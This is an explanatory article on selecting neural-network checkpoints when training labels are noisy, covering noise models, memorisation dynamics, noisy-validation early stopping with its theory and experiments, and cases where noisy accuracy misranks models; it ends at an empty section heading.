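# Choosing training checkpoints when no clean labels exist, and the bias of choosing them on clean test accuracy

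## Why the choice of checkpoint matters when labels are wrong

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog" or tissue samples into nine tissue types. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Some of those labels are wrong, because crowdworkers make mistakes, labels from web searches are unreliable, and doctors who read the same scan often disagree. An example's clean label is its true class, and its noisy label is the class recorded in the dataset, which may be wrong. The noise rate is the fraction of examples whose recorded class is wrong.

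A network's predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps so that the predictions agree better with the recorded labels in the training set. One pass through the training set is an epoch, and many runs last for dozens or hundreds of epochs. Saving the weights at the end of an epoch produces a checkpoint, so one run can produce a few hundred slightly different classifiers, and somebody has to decide which to keep. Early stopping means keeping a checkpoint from before the end because the later ones are expected to be worse.

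Practitioners normally hold a validation set back from training and use it to compare checkpoints and choose hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the step size, the number of epochs, or the estimate of the noise rate that some noise-handling methods need. They keep a separate test set out of all these choices and use it to measure the resulting classifier. This routine works well when all the labels are clean. When labels are noisy, the validation set is usually a slice of the same flawed data. Many researchers who study the problem, however, start from a clean dataset and corrupt the training labels on purpose, so they still have the true classes, and their test sets are clean.

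### Three kinds of label noise

The kinds of label errors matter as much as their number. The standard way to describe them is a transition matrix T, whose entry T(i,j) is the probability that an example of true class i is labeled j. Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal gives the probability of a correct label for each class. Here are two invented cases for a collection of bird photographs.

| True class | Symmetric: crow | Symmetric: raven | Symmetric: robin | Asymmetric: crow | Asymmetric: raven | Asymmetric: robin |
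|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crow | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| raven | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| robin | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Symmetric noise mislabels every example at the same rate and spreads the errors evenly over the wrong classes. With C classes and a noise rate of ξ, the diagonal entries are 1 − ξ and all the others are ξ/(C − 1) (*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, 2026). For three classes and a rate of 30%, these are the 0.70 and 0.15 on the left of the table.

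Asymmetric noise depends on the true class and makes some wrong labels more likely than others. An amateur birdwatcher could well mistake a raven for a crow, but is unlikely to mistake it for a robin. If the three birds are equally common, the overall noise rate in the right half of the table is about 13%, although nearly a third of the ravens are mislabelled. Benchmarks often use an extreme version called pair noise, in which all mislabelled examples from an affected class get the same wrong label. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* rates it as harder than symmetric noise because the wrong labels look plausible.

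In instance-dependent noise, the probability of an error varies with the example. A distant raven photographed at dusk gets a wrong label more often than one in full sunlight. No single table can describe this, because each photograph needs its own row. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) constructs such rows for medical images. A classifier trained on clean data predicts class probabilities for each image. Removing the true class and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives a distribution π over plausible mistakes. Each image also gets its own flip rate q, drawn at random around the intended noise rate. Its row assigns 1 − q to the true class and divides q among the others in proportion to π. The likely wrong labels therefore depend on the image, but the probability of an error is drawn at random, so the method only partly reproduces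 the mistakes of a tired annotator.

Human errors fit none of the three models exactly. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) examined labels that people gave to images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. A mixture of symmetric and asymmetric matrices described the errors best, but they were more complex than any noise that depends only on the class.

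A published noise rate can also overstate the share of wrong labels, because some studies draw the replacement label from all the classes, including the true one. With ten classes and a nominal rate of 40%, only 36% of the labels end up wrong, by the formula for this variant in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026).

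### Early learning, then memorisation

A network with enough weights can fit any set of labels, even random ones, but the choice of checkpoint matters because it does not fit them all at the same time. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared training on real data with training on random data. In one experiment they trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network classified many images correctly in almost every run and others incorrectly in almost every run. On random data, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. They took the easy images as evidence of simple patterns, shared by many examples, that a network learns within the first epoch, before it memorises single examples.

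Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, explain why networks fit correct labels before wrong ones. With the usual cross-entropy loss, each example pushes on the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label. If an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, every example has the same gap of 0.9 on its recorded class. The correctly labelled examples of a class push in a common direction and the mislabelled ones in various others, so the correctly labelled majority determines what the network learns first. Once the network has learned the pattern and gives the true class a probability of 0.95, a correctly labelled example has a gap of only 0.05, while a mislabelled one has a gap of nearly 1 on its recorded class, about twenty times as large. The wrong labels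 then dominate the training steps, and the network starts to fit them one by one.

Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a simple linear classifier separating two clouds of points. Their proof assumes that the clouds are tight and that there are nearly as many dimensions as examples. Early in training, the steps point towards the correct boundary, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples improves. In the limit of long training, the classifier reproduces every wrong label. They saw the same two phases in a 34-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped.

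The training curves of Baygorrea and Gomes show how much the choice of checkpoint can affect accuracy. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They replaced a fraction of the 60,000 training labels, called the noise rate, with random wrong digits. They trained for 200 epochs and measured accuracy after each one on 10,000 test images with clean labels. The table gives means over ten runs at each noise rate.

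| Noise rate | Best clean test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Accuracy at epoch 200 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109.1 | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% | 11.8 |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% | 30.6 |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% | 51.8 |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% | 66.3 |

On clean data, the choice among later checkpoints hardly matters. With 40% of the labels wrong, the same network classified 96.5% of the test images correctly near epoch 5 but only 65.9% at epoch 200. At epoch 5 it assigned the true digit to 95.7% of the training images that carried a wrong label. Memorisation began around epoch 12 and was half complete by about epoch 20, and by the end the network reproduced 98% of the wrong labels. Meanwhile, its agreement with the recorded training labels rose from 59.1% to 98.7%, so the model would have seemed to keep improving to anyone who tracked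 only that figure.

In the row for 80% noise, the network reached 86.3% even though only one in five of the labels it saw was correct. This was possible because the errors were symmetric. Each of the nine wrong digits received about 9% of the labels of a class, so the true digit, with 20%, was still the most common. The network could learn this pattern for about three epochs.

These results come from one small architecture and an easy dataset. Still, they barely changed when Baygorrea and Gomes swapped the optimiser, the rule that computes the training steps. Keeping the final epoch then lowered accuracy by 39.8 points, averaged over the four noise rates, compared with 40.3 before the swap. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the drop was 35.7 points. With pair noise at rates of 10% to 40% on MNIST, it averaged 18.2 points.

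### Networks that do not get worse

The decline is common but not universal. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks of various sizes to tell cats from dogs. A fifth of the training set consisted of 1,400 car images randomly labeled as cat or dog. Small and shallow networks showed the decline. The larger, deeper ones reached their best accuracy on new cats and dogs only after they had fitted every random label, and stopping earlier gave almost no benefit. The results were similar when cat and dog images were given the random labels instead, although some architectures then showed a visible decline.

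Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also analysed a kernel method, a simpler kind of learner whose whole course of training they could calculate. Whether early stopping helps depends on the fraction of random labels and on how the kernel divides its capacity between the shared rule and the individual exceptions, but not on the number of training examples. For one kernel, training to the end was best until the fraction of random labels reached 26%, above which stopping earlier gained a few tenths of a percentage point.

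These results are in tension with those of Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025). In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, they found that the test error of a fairly deep network, an 18-layer residual network, fell to a minimum and then rose as the network fitted the mislabelled examples. The task may be one reason for the difference. With two classes, a random label is right half of the time, so assigning random labels to 20% of cat and dog images makes only about 10% of the labels wrong. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open which features of a large network protect it.

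Memorising wrong labels can also be harmless in language models. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes models that learned addition from data with some wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000 they gave the correct sum for nearly all of these corrupted problems. They then memorised the wrong sums, but at the end of training they were still almost perfect on new problems. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found an exception to this order on modular arithmetic and MNIST. When every training step used the whole training set, models fitted the wrong labels slightly before the correct ones. Ordinary training uses small batches, so this exception has limited practical importance.

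These exceptions make it harder to choose a checkpoint when the dataset is noisy. The last checkpoint may be the best of the run or 50 points below the best, and training accuracy is very high in both cases.

### Three accuracies for one training run

A claim that a method "reaches 96% under 40% label noise" is therefore incomplete without the checkpoint at which accuracy was measured. Ma and colleagues report three figures for every method they test. Best-epoch accuracy (B) is the highest clean test accuracy at any epoch. Last-epochs accuracy (L) is the average clean test accuracy over the final few epochs. Validation-selected accuracy (V) is the clean test accuracy of the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation accuracy. Noisy validation accuracy is the fraction of held-out examples for which the model's prediction matches the noisy label.

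| Figure | Checkpoint it describes | Labels that pick the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| B | the best of the run on the test set | clean test labels |
| L | the last few, averaged | none |
| V | the best on the validation set | noisy validation labels |

B, L and V all need clean test labels for the final measurement. Ma and colleagues object to both B and L because they require the test set, but the objection fits B much better. Anybody can keep the last checkpoint without seeing a clean label, though it is often a poor choice. (L also depends on clean labels if the researcher set the length of the run by looking at test accuracy.) B requires oracle selection, which means picking a checkpoint or a hyperparameter with clean labels that the problem assumes are unavailable. V usually leaves fewer examples for training, because the held-out examples come out of the training set.

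Selection regret is the accuracy of the best checkpoint minus that of the checkpoint one keeps. In the MNIST runs with 40% label noise, the best checkpoint's accuracy is 96.5%, and keeping the final checkpoint gives a regret of 30.6 percentage points. A rule that picked epoch 5 without clean labels would avoid nearly all of that regret.

Practitioners need to know how to choose a good checkpoint and good hyperparameters when any of the available labels may be wrong. Readers of published comparisons also need to know how far to trust a reported accuracy when the checkpoint was chosen using clean labels, and whether one method would still outperform another if the checkpoints had been chosen without them.

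## Selecting on noisy validation accuracy

A common way to choose a checkpoint without clean labels is to run ordinary early stopping on held-out noisy data, as if its labels were correct. This provably works for symmetric noise, given enough held-out examples, even though the held-out labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels. The proofs are much weaker for other kinds of noise, but in experiments the method usually comes close to early stopping with clean labels.

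### The procedure

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, set out the steps as an algorithm:

1. Split the noisy dataset at random into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train for one epoch, then measure noisy validation accuracy.
3. If this is the highest accuracy so far, save the checkpoint and set a counter to zero. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the counter reaches a limit fixed in advance, called the patience.
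5. Restore the saved checkpoint.

Their experiments used a patience of 10 epochs and a validation set of 15% of the data. The random split matters because it gives the training and validation sets the same noise. If the validation set came from a different website or group of annotators, its errors could follow a different pattern, and the theory behind the procedure would not apply directly.

The last step, restoring the saved weights, is easy to forget. In the MNIST runs with 40% label noise, the best checkpoint came near epoch 5, so a patience of 10 would end training near epoch 15. By then the network has begun to memorise wrong labels, and the current weights are worse than the saved ones.

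Toner and Storkey monitor accuracy, while many practitioners monitor the validation loss. The choice matters because, as *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out, early stopping in effect picks one model from all the checkpoints of a run, and the validation measure determines which. Label noise is one reason to prefer accuracy. Suppose one checkpoint gives every photograph of a raven a probability of 0.70 for "raven" and 0.15 for each of "crow" and "robin". A later checkpoint gives 0.99 and 0.005. Both classify every raven correctly, so they have the same accuracy however the ravens are labelled. But on a raven labelled "crow", the cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability for the recorded class) is 1.9 for the earlier checkpoint and 5.3 for the later one. If 30% of the ravens have wrong labels, the average loss is 0.82 for the earlier checkpoint and 1.60 for the later one.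 Somebody monitoring the loss would therefore discard the later checkpoint only because it gave the right answer a higher probability.

### Why symmetric noise preserves the ranking

Let A be a model's clean accuracy, c the number of classes and η the noise rate. Consider a held-out example that the model classifies correctly. Its recorded label agrees with the prediction if the label is correct, which has probability 1 − η. Now consider an example that the model gets wrong. The recorded label agrees with the prediction only if the label is wrong too and happens to be the same wrong class. Symmetric noise spreads its errors evenly over c − 1 wrong classes, so this has probability η/(c − 1). Adding the two cases gives

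noisy accuracy = A(1 − η) + (1 − A) · η/(c − 1)

and collecting the terms in A gives

noisy accuracy = η/(c − 1) + A · (1 − cη/(c − 1)).

Expected noisy accuracy is a linear function of clean accuracy A. Every checkpoint has the same number of classes c and noise rate η, so the checkpoint with the higher clean accuracy also has the higher expected noisy accuracy if the slope is positive. The slope is positive when η is below (c − 1)/c, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Ranking checkpoints this way doesn't require knowing the noise rate.

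In the MNIST runs with 40% noise, clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 65.9%. By the formula, this corresponds to a fall in noisy validation accuracy from 58.1% to 41.1%. Even a perfect classifier would score only 60%, because 40% of the recorded labels are wrong, so 58.1% is close to a perfect classifier's score. Accuracy on the noisy training labels can't be used instead, because it rises as the network memorises their errors. The network is not trained on the validation labels, so it can match a wrong one only by chance.

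Toner and Storkey checked the formula on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. They plotted noisy accuracy against clean accuracy after each of about 100 epochs, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

They also proved that symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the ranking for every set of models and every dataset. If errors are still spread evenly over the wrong classes but some examples have a higher noise rate than others, the formula gains a term for the covariance between the noise rate and the model's correctness. A model that is right mainly on the cleanly labelled examples gets a higher score than one with the same clean accuracy whose correct answers are less concentrated there. The ranking is reliable only when this term is about the same for all the checkpoints.

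### How precisely noisy labels rank two checkpoints

The formula gives expected accuracy, but accuracy measured on a finite validation set varies around that value by chance. This sampling error matters more when the slope is small, because a difference in clean accuracy is multiplied by the slope when measured on noisy labels. With ten classes, the slope is 0.56 at 40% noise and only 0.11 at 80%.

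Suppose two checkpoints make different predictions on 5% of 5,000 validation examples. Only those examples can affect the difference in the number of correct predictions, and each changes it by at most one. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is therefore at most √(0.05/5,000), or 0.32 percentage points. Dividing by the slope converts this to about 0.6 points of clean accuracy at 40% noise and 2.8 points at 80%.

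| Noise rate (ten classes) | Slope | Largest standard error, 5,000 examples | Largest standard error, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 80% | 0.11 | 2.8 points | 9.0 points |

These are upper limits, and they are pessimistic at high noise rates. When one checkpoint is right about an example and the other is wrong, the recorded label often matches neither, so the example doesn't affect the comparison. At 80% noise, the label matches one of them only 29% of the time. Accounting for this reduces the 2.8 points to about 1.5.

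The slope also depends on the number of classes. With two classes, 40% noise already reduces it to 0.2. Comparing hyperparameters is harder than comparing checkpoints of one run, because separately trained networks disagree on more examples. If they disagree on 20% of the examples, all the figures in the table double.

Scoring every checkpoint on the same validation examples makes similar checkpoints easier to compare, because an unlucky batch of labels lowers both scores together. With a fresh set of 5,000 examples for each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference between two scores at 40% noise would be about 1 point on the noisy scale, three times as large as with a shared set. Toner and Storkey do list the correlation between scores on a shared set as a possible source of error when that set is small.

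A larger validation set improves precision but leaves less data for training. Yuan and colleagues give this trade-off as their reason for looking for a method without validation data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization* (2022) also objects that the number of noisy labels needed to replace one clean label depends on the noise rate and the model's true error rate, both unknown in practice. This makes it hard to decide how many examples to hold out. In the paper's experiments, accuracy on a small noisy validation set correlated very weakly with test accuracy.

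### What the theorems guarantee for other noise

Under asymmetric noise, noisy accuracy is no longer a linear function of clean accuracy, but a weaker result still holds. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) assume that the noisy label depends only on the true class, that for every class the correct label is more common than any single wrong one, and that a perfect classifier exists among the models that training could produce. Their Theorem 1 states that this classifier has the highest possible noisy accuracy, which is 1 minus the noise rate. As a model's noisy accuracy approaches this maximum, its clean accuracy approaches 100%.

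The proof uses the confusion matrix C, whose entry C(i,j) is the fraction of examples of true class i that the model assigns to class j. A model's noisy accuracy on class i is the sum of T(i,j) · C(i,j) over all j, where T is the transition matrix. Each row of C adds up to 1, so this accuracy is a weighted average of the entries in row i of T. The largest entry in that row is T(i,i), so the average is highest when all the weight is on T(i,i), which happens when the model classifies every example of class i correctly.

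Each mistake therefore costs the gap T(i,i) − T(i,j) on the noisy scale. Chen and colleagues use the smallest gap to derive a limit on clean error:

clean error ≤ (maximum noisy accuracy − model's noisy accuracy) / smallest gap.

In the asymmetric example with crows, ravens and robins, 70% of the ravens had the right label and 30% had the label "crow", so the smallest gap is 0.4. The maximum noisy accuracy is 86.7%. If a model scores 84.7%, 2 points below the maximum, at most 5% of its predictions are wrong. But if a model is 10 points below, its clean error could be 10% (if all its mistakes are on robins, where each point of clean error lowers noisy accuracy by a full point) or 25% (if all its mistakes are labeling ravens as crows). Noisy accuracy can therefore rank two such models in the wrong order. Theorem 1 is informative about models close to the maximum, but many networks trained on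 noisy data never get that close. With symmetric noise, all the gaps are equal to the slope of the straight line.

By Theorem 3, for one fixed classifier and n noisy validation examples, the expected noisy accuracy is at least the measured accuracy minus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 examples and 99% confidence, the subtracted term is 0.048. Chen and colleagues conclude that a small noisy validation set is reliable enough for model selection.

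That conclusion goes beyond the theorem. The highest of 200 scores is probably partly luck, so the bound has to hold for all 200 checkpoints at once. The usual correction divides the 1% risk of failure among them, which widens the margin from 4.8 to 7.0 points. The best checkpoint might also have been unlucky, so the bound on the accuracy lost is about twice that, or 14 points on the noisy scale. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, this equals 25 points of clean accuracy, so the guarantee has little practical value. The actual errors are much smaller because similar checkpoints share most of their predictions, which Theorem 3 does not take into account.

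### Choosing a teacher with noisy labels

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with a two-step method. They first trained a network on noisy labels and kept the checkpoint with the highest noisy validation accuracy, which they called the teacher. They then replaced the training labels with the teacher's predictions, trained a second network (the student), and selected its checkpoint in the same way. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they corrupted the 50,000 training labels, set aside 5,000 of those examples for validation, and trained for up to 200 epochs. The table gives average clean test accuracy over three runs with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

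| Dataset and noise | Last epoch | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 86.3% | 93.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40% | 74.2% | 90.1% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 59.2% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 79.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 56.0% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 38.3% | 57.9% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-100, asymmetric 40% | 51.1% | 54.5% | 55.6% |

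The teacher's gain in accuracy over the last epoch comes from selection alone. This gain was 16 points on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and 3 points on CIFAR-100 with asymmetric noise. The student's further gain comes mostly from better training labels.

They repeated the experiment with three training methods designed to resist label noise. These methods left less for selection to correct, and it often changed accuracy by less than a point. It helped much more in a few cases where training had collapsed. With DMI, a loss function based on information theory, the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise had an accuracy of 11.7%, barely above guessing, while the selected teacher reached 79.4%. Across both datasets, all four training methods and six noise settings, the teacher beat the last epoch in 42 of 48 cases and was never more than about 0.2 points behind.

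The result was less favourable in an additional run without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as flips and crops). On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, the teacher reached 41.2%, below the last epoch's 42.3%.

Beating the last epoch is easy when the last epoch is bad, and the selection regret can't be calculated from these results because Chen and colleagues did not report the best checkpoint of each CIFAR run. Their experiment on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors and a smaller set of clean labels, is a more direct test. They selected checkpoints once with 14,000 clean validation labels and once with 14,000 noisy ones. With cross-entropy loss, the teacher's accuracy was 69.0% with clean validation and 69.1% with noisy validation, both about 1.1 points higher than at the last epoch. This experiment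 used real label noise, but selection had so little to gain that a noisy validation set could not have done much worse than a clean one.

### Noisy stopping against clean stopping

Toner and Storkey made the same comparison on a much wider range of noise. They trained networks on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, and ran each combination three times. Four datasets had symmetric noise, four had asymmetric noise, and two had noise that varied across examples. They compared three policies: noisy stopping (the algorithm above), clean stopping (the same algorithm with clean validation labels), and training for a fixed number of epochs (100 to 150). The table gives the average clean test accuracy with cross-entropy loss for seven of the datasets.

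| Dataset and noise | Noisy stopping | Clean stopping | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, symmetric 72% | 88.4% | 88.3% | 34.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST, symmetric 54% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 59.5% | 63.7% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 60% | 51.9% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| MNIST, asymmetric | 95.3% | 95.3% | 83.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, asymmetric | 72.8% | 74.2% | 68.6% |
| EMNIST, instance-dependent | 91.6% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

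(The published rates for the first two rows are 80% and 60%, but one in ten of the redrawn labels was the original one. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters.)

Toner and Storkey report that noisy stopping did as well as clean stopping in 93% of the combinations, and better than no stopping in 75%. They count two results as equal when the ranges given by their standard deviations overlap, which is a generous criterion with only three runs per combination. On EMNIST with squared-error loss, for example, noisy stopping averaged 53.9% and clean stopping 75.1%, but the noisy result had a standard deviation of 27.9 points, so the ranges overlap. By a stricter count, noisy stopping was more than one point behind clean stopping in only 11 of the 60 combinations.

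The theory does not explain why selecting on noisy accuracy worked so well with asymmetric noise. Toner and Storkey derived a very loose limit on the possible loss of accuracy. With 40% pair noise and a peak noisy accuracy of 50%, the limit is 33 points, but they typically found losses within one point. They suggest that the reason is how networks learn. Under asymmetric noise, some mistakes reduce noisy accuracy less than others, which would distort the choice of checkpoint if one kind of mistake became rarer while another became more common. In practice, the rates of the different kinds of mistakes seem to fall and rise together. When they trained a network on three MNIST digits with asymmetric noise, predictions of the second most likely noisy label were rarest at epoch 5, and predictions of the least likely one at epoch 6. If all mistakes are rarest at about the same epoch, noisy accuracy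 also peaks around then, however the noise weights them. Other learners may not behave this way, since using noisy accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree gave a tree 18 points below the best one.

### Patience and late rises in accuracy

On one of the ten datasets, CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, stopping was a mistake with every loss function. In this dataset, 40% of the images in five classes had the label of a similar class, such as "horse" for a deer, so 20% of all labels were wrong.

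| Loss function | Noisy stopping | Clean stopping | No stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.6% | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| Squared error | 82.6% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 82.5% | 82.1% | 86.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 81.4% | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| Forward-corrected cross-entropy | 84.6% | 85.4% | 89.6% |
| Backward-corrected cross-entropy | 74.9% | 76.9% | 84.8% |

The first two differences are well within the variation between runs. The others range from about 4 to 10 points in favour of training to the end. Noisy labels cannot be the main cause, because clean stopping also did worse than training to the end. Clean stopping keeps the best checkpoint reached before training stops, as judged by thousands of clean labels, so if the final checkpoint was much better, the improvement must have come after that point. In the other results, clean stopping also fell below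 no stopping in all but one of the combinations where noisy stopping did.

The likely cause is the patience of 10 epochs. Suppose that validation accuracy peaks at epoch 20, dips, and then exceeds that peak at epoch 35. Training with a patience of 10 stops at epoch 30, before it produces the later checkpoints that a patience of 20 would reach.

Toner and Storkey discuss one cause of such late rises, epoch-wise double descent, in which clean test accuracy rises, falls as the network fits the wrong labels, and then rises again. When only about 5% of the labels are wrong, the second peak can be higher than the first. They present this as a general risk of early stopping and do not trace the CIFAR-10 results to it. It is not possible to tell from the final accuracies alone whether accuracy in those runs fell and rose again or only paused during a long, slow rise.

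Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks performed best only after fitting every random label. In their simulations with a kernel method, performance also improved late, but for a different reason. When training started from large random coefficients, the learner memorised the random labels before it had finished learning the general rule. In such cases the usual assumption behind early stopping, that the general rule is learned first, is wrong, and a short patience can only do harm.

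Changes in the step size are a more ordinary cause. Chen and colleagues cut the step size to a fifth of its value at epochs 60, 120 and 160, and accuracy often jumps after a cut like this. Early stopping with a patience of 10 could have ended a run before the first cut. They trained to the end and then chose among all the checkpoints.

Noisy labels make a short patience even riskier because small improvements are hard to see. On a validation set of 5,000 clean labels, a checkpoint that is half a percentage point more accurate than the previous best matches 25 more labels. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, it matches about 14 more, and with 80% noise about 3 more. One lucky score early in training can therefore be high enough that better checkpoints fail to beat it for ten epochs in a row.

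The safest course is to train for the full schedule, save every checkpoint, and keep the one with the highest noisy validation accuracy. This requires extra computing time but no extra labels. It also seems to work on the troublesome dataset, CIFAR-10 with the same asymmetric noise. When Toner and Storkey plotted whole runs on it, the checkpoint chosen this way was generally within one point of the best.

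### Later tests

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested this independently on the MNIST runs whose training curves show such steep declines. They split the 10,000 test images in half. They gave the first half noisy labels, drawn the same way as the training labels, and used them to choose among the 200 checkpoints of each run. On the second half, they measured how much clean accuracy the choice lost relative to the best epoch. The table shows this selection regret in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

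| Noise rate | Final epoch | 500 noisy labels | 1,000 noisy labels | 5,000 noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 12.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 60% | 52.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 66.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

At noise rates up to 60%, even 500 noisy labels were enough to choose a checkpoint within half a point of the best. The size of the validation set began to matter at 80%, where the slope is only 0.11. This agrees with the precision calculation, although the losses are mostly smaller than the standard errors in it, probably because the checkpoints around the peak are almost equally good and choosing the wrong one loses little accuracy.

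The method also worked when Baygorrea and Gomes changed the conditions. With 1,000 noisy validation labels, the average regret was 0.7 points on MNIST with pair noise, 1.2 on Fashion-MNIST with symmetric noise and 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST with pair noise. In each case this was far less than the regret from keeping the final epoch. However, all the runs used the same small network. The validation images also came from outside the training set, so the figures don't include the accuracy lost by training on less data.

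Theoretical support has also grown. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses training in two stages and proves that, under its assumptions, there is a point at which the training loss is below ln 2 for correctly labelled examples and above ln 2 for mislabelled ones. For two classes, the network then gives the recorded label a probability above one half when the label is correct and below one half when it is wrong. This is a good point to stop training, and the paper recommends using the peak of validation accuracy to find it in practice.

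*When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?* (2023) provides less favourable evidence. It compares methods that use additional information about the labels during training, such as who supplied them. Its main experiments used small validation sets with very noisy labels for early stopping and for choosing hyperparameters. Most of the methods became more accurate when both tasks used clean labels for the same validation examples. Compared with the experiments of Baygorrea and Gomes, these had fewer validation examples, higher noise rates and comparisons between separately trained models, all of which should make noisy validation less reliable according to the calculation of precision. Under these conditions, a practitioner can expect noisy validation to avoid the worst checkpoints, but should not rely on it to separate settings whose scores differ by a point or two.

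## When noisy validation picks the wrong model

Selecting checkpoints by noisy validation accuracy worked well in most experiments, even with asymmetric noise. But noisy accuracy can rank two models in the wrong order because some mistakes lower it much more than others. This can happen even with unlimited validation data and mostly correct labels in every class.

### Two models in the wrong order

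Suppose a dataset has two equally common classes. Every example of class 0 is labeled correctly, but 40% of the examples of class 1 are labeled class 0, so 20% of all labels are wrong. Two models make different mistakes on this data.

| | Class 0 correct | Class 1 correct | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 100% | 80% | 90% | 78% |
| Model G | 88% | 100% | 94% | 74% |

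G is 4 points more accurate than F, but F scores 4 points higher on the noisy labels. F matches every label in class 0. In class 1, its correct answers match the label 60% of the time and its mistakes match 40% of the time, so it matches 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of the labels. Its average across the two classes is 78%. G matches 88% of the labels in class 0 and 60% in class 1, which averages 74%.

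A mistake on class 0 always loses a match. A mistake on class 1 loses a match if the label is correct but gains one if the label is wrong, so on average it loses 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of a match, a fifth as much. All of F's mistakes are on class 1. G makes fewer mistakes, but each loses a full match.

The risk of picking the wrong model depends on how asymmetric the label noise is. If a fraction r of class 1 has the wrong label, a mistake on that class lowers noisy accuracy on average by only 1 − 2r times as much as a mistake on class 0. A rival that makes mistakes only on class 0 is truly better than F if its error rate there is below 20%, but it gets the higher noisy accuracy only if that rate is below 20% × (1 − 2r). With r = 40%, this limit is 4%, so F wrongly beats every rival with an error rate between 4% and 20%. With r = 10%, the limit is 16%, so F wrongly beats only rivals close to it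 in clean accuracy.

More validation data makes the wrong choice more certain. With 5,000 held-out examples, the standard error of the difference between F and G is at most 0.6 points, so F's 4-point lead is very unlikely to disappear by chance. The theorem of Chen and colleagues implies that a perfect model would score 80% and beat both, but that doesn't help someone choose between F and G.

### Which noise guarantees the right choice

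The guarantee that Toner and Storkey proved for every set of models requires errors to be spread evenly over the wrong classes. It also requires the noise to be uniform, meaning that the error probabilities are the same for every example of a class, and class-preserving, meaning that the most probable recorded class for every input is also its most probable true class.

The proof that no other noise qualifies uses a dataset in which all the examples look the same, so models differ only in the one class they predict. The ranking is then correct only if the recorded classes have the same order of frequency as the true classes, including ties. If every example is a raven, crows and robins are tied at zero, so the labels "crow" and "robin" must be equally common. The errors on ravens must therefore be spread evenly. If an example is equally likely to be any of the three birds, the three labels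 must also be equally common, so each class must gain as many labels as it loses. Together, these conditions require the same error rate on every class. The rate must also be the same for every example, because otherwise the covariance between the noise rate and a model's correctness can change the ranking.

The noise in the example of F and G fails the second condition, because it turns two equally common classes into 70% and 30% of the labels. But the theorem only establishes that some set of models will end up in the wrong order, not how often this happens with the models that people actually compare.

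### A decision tree and a network on the same data

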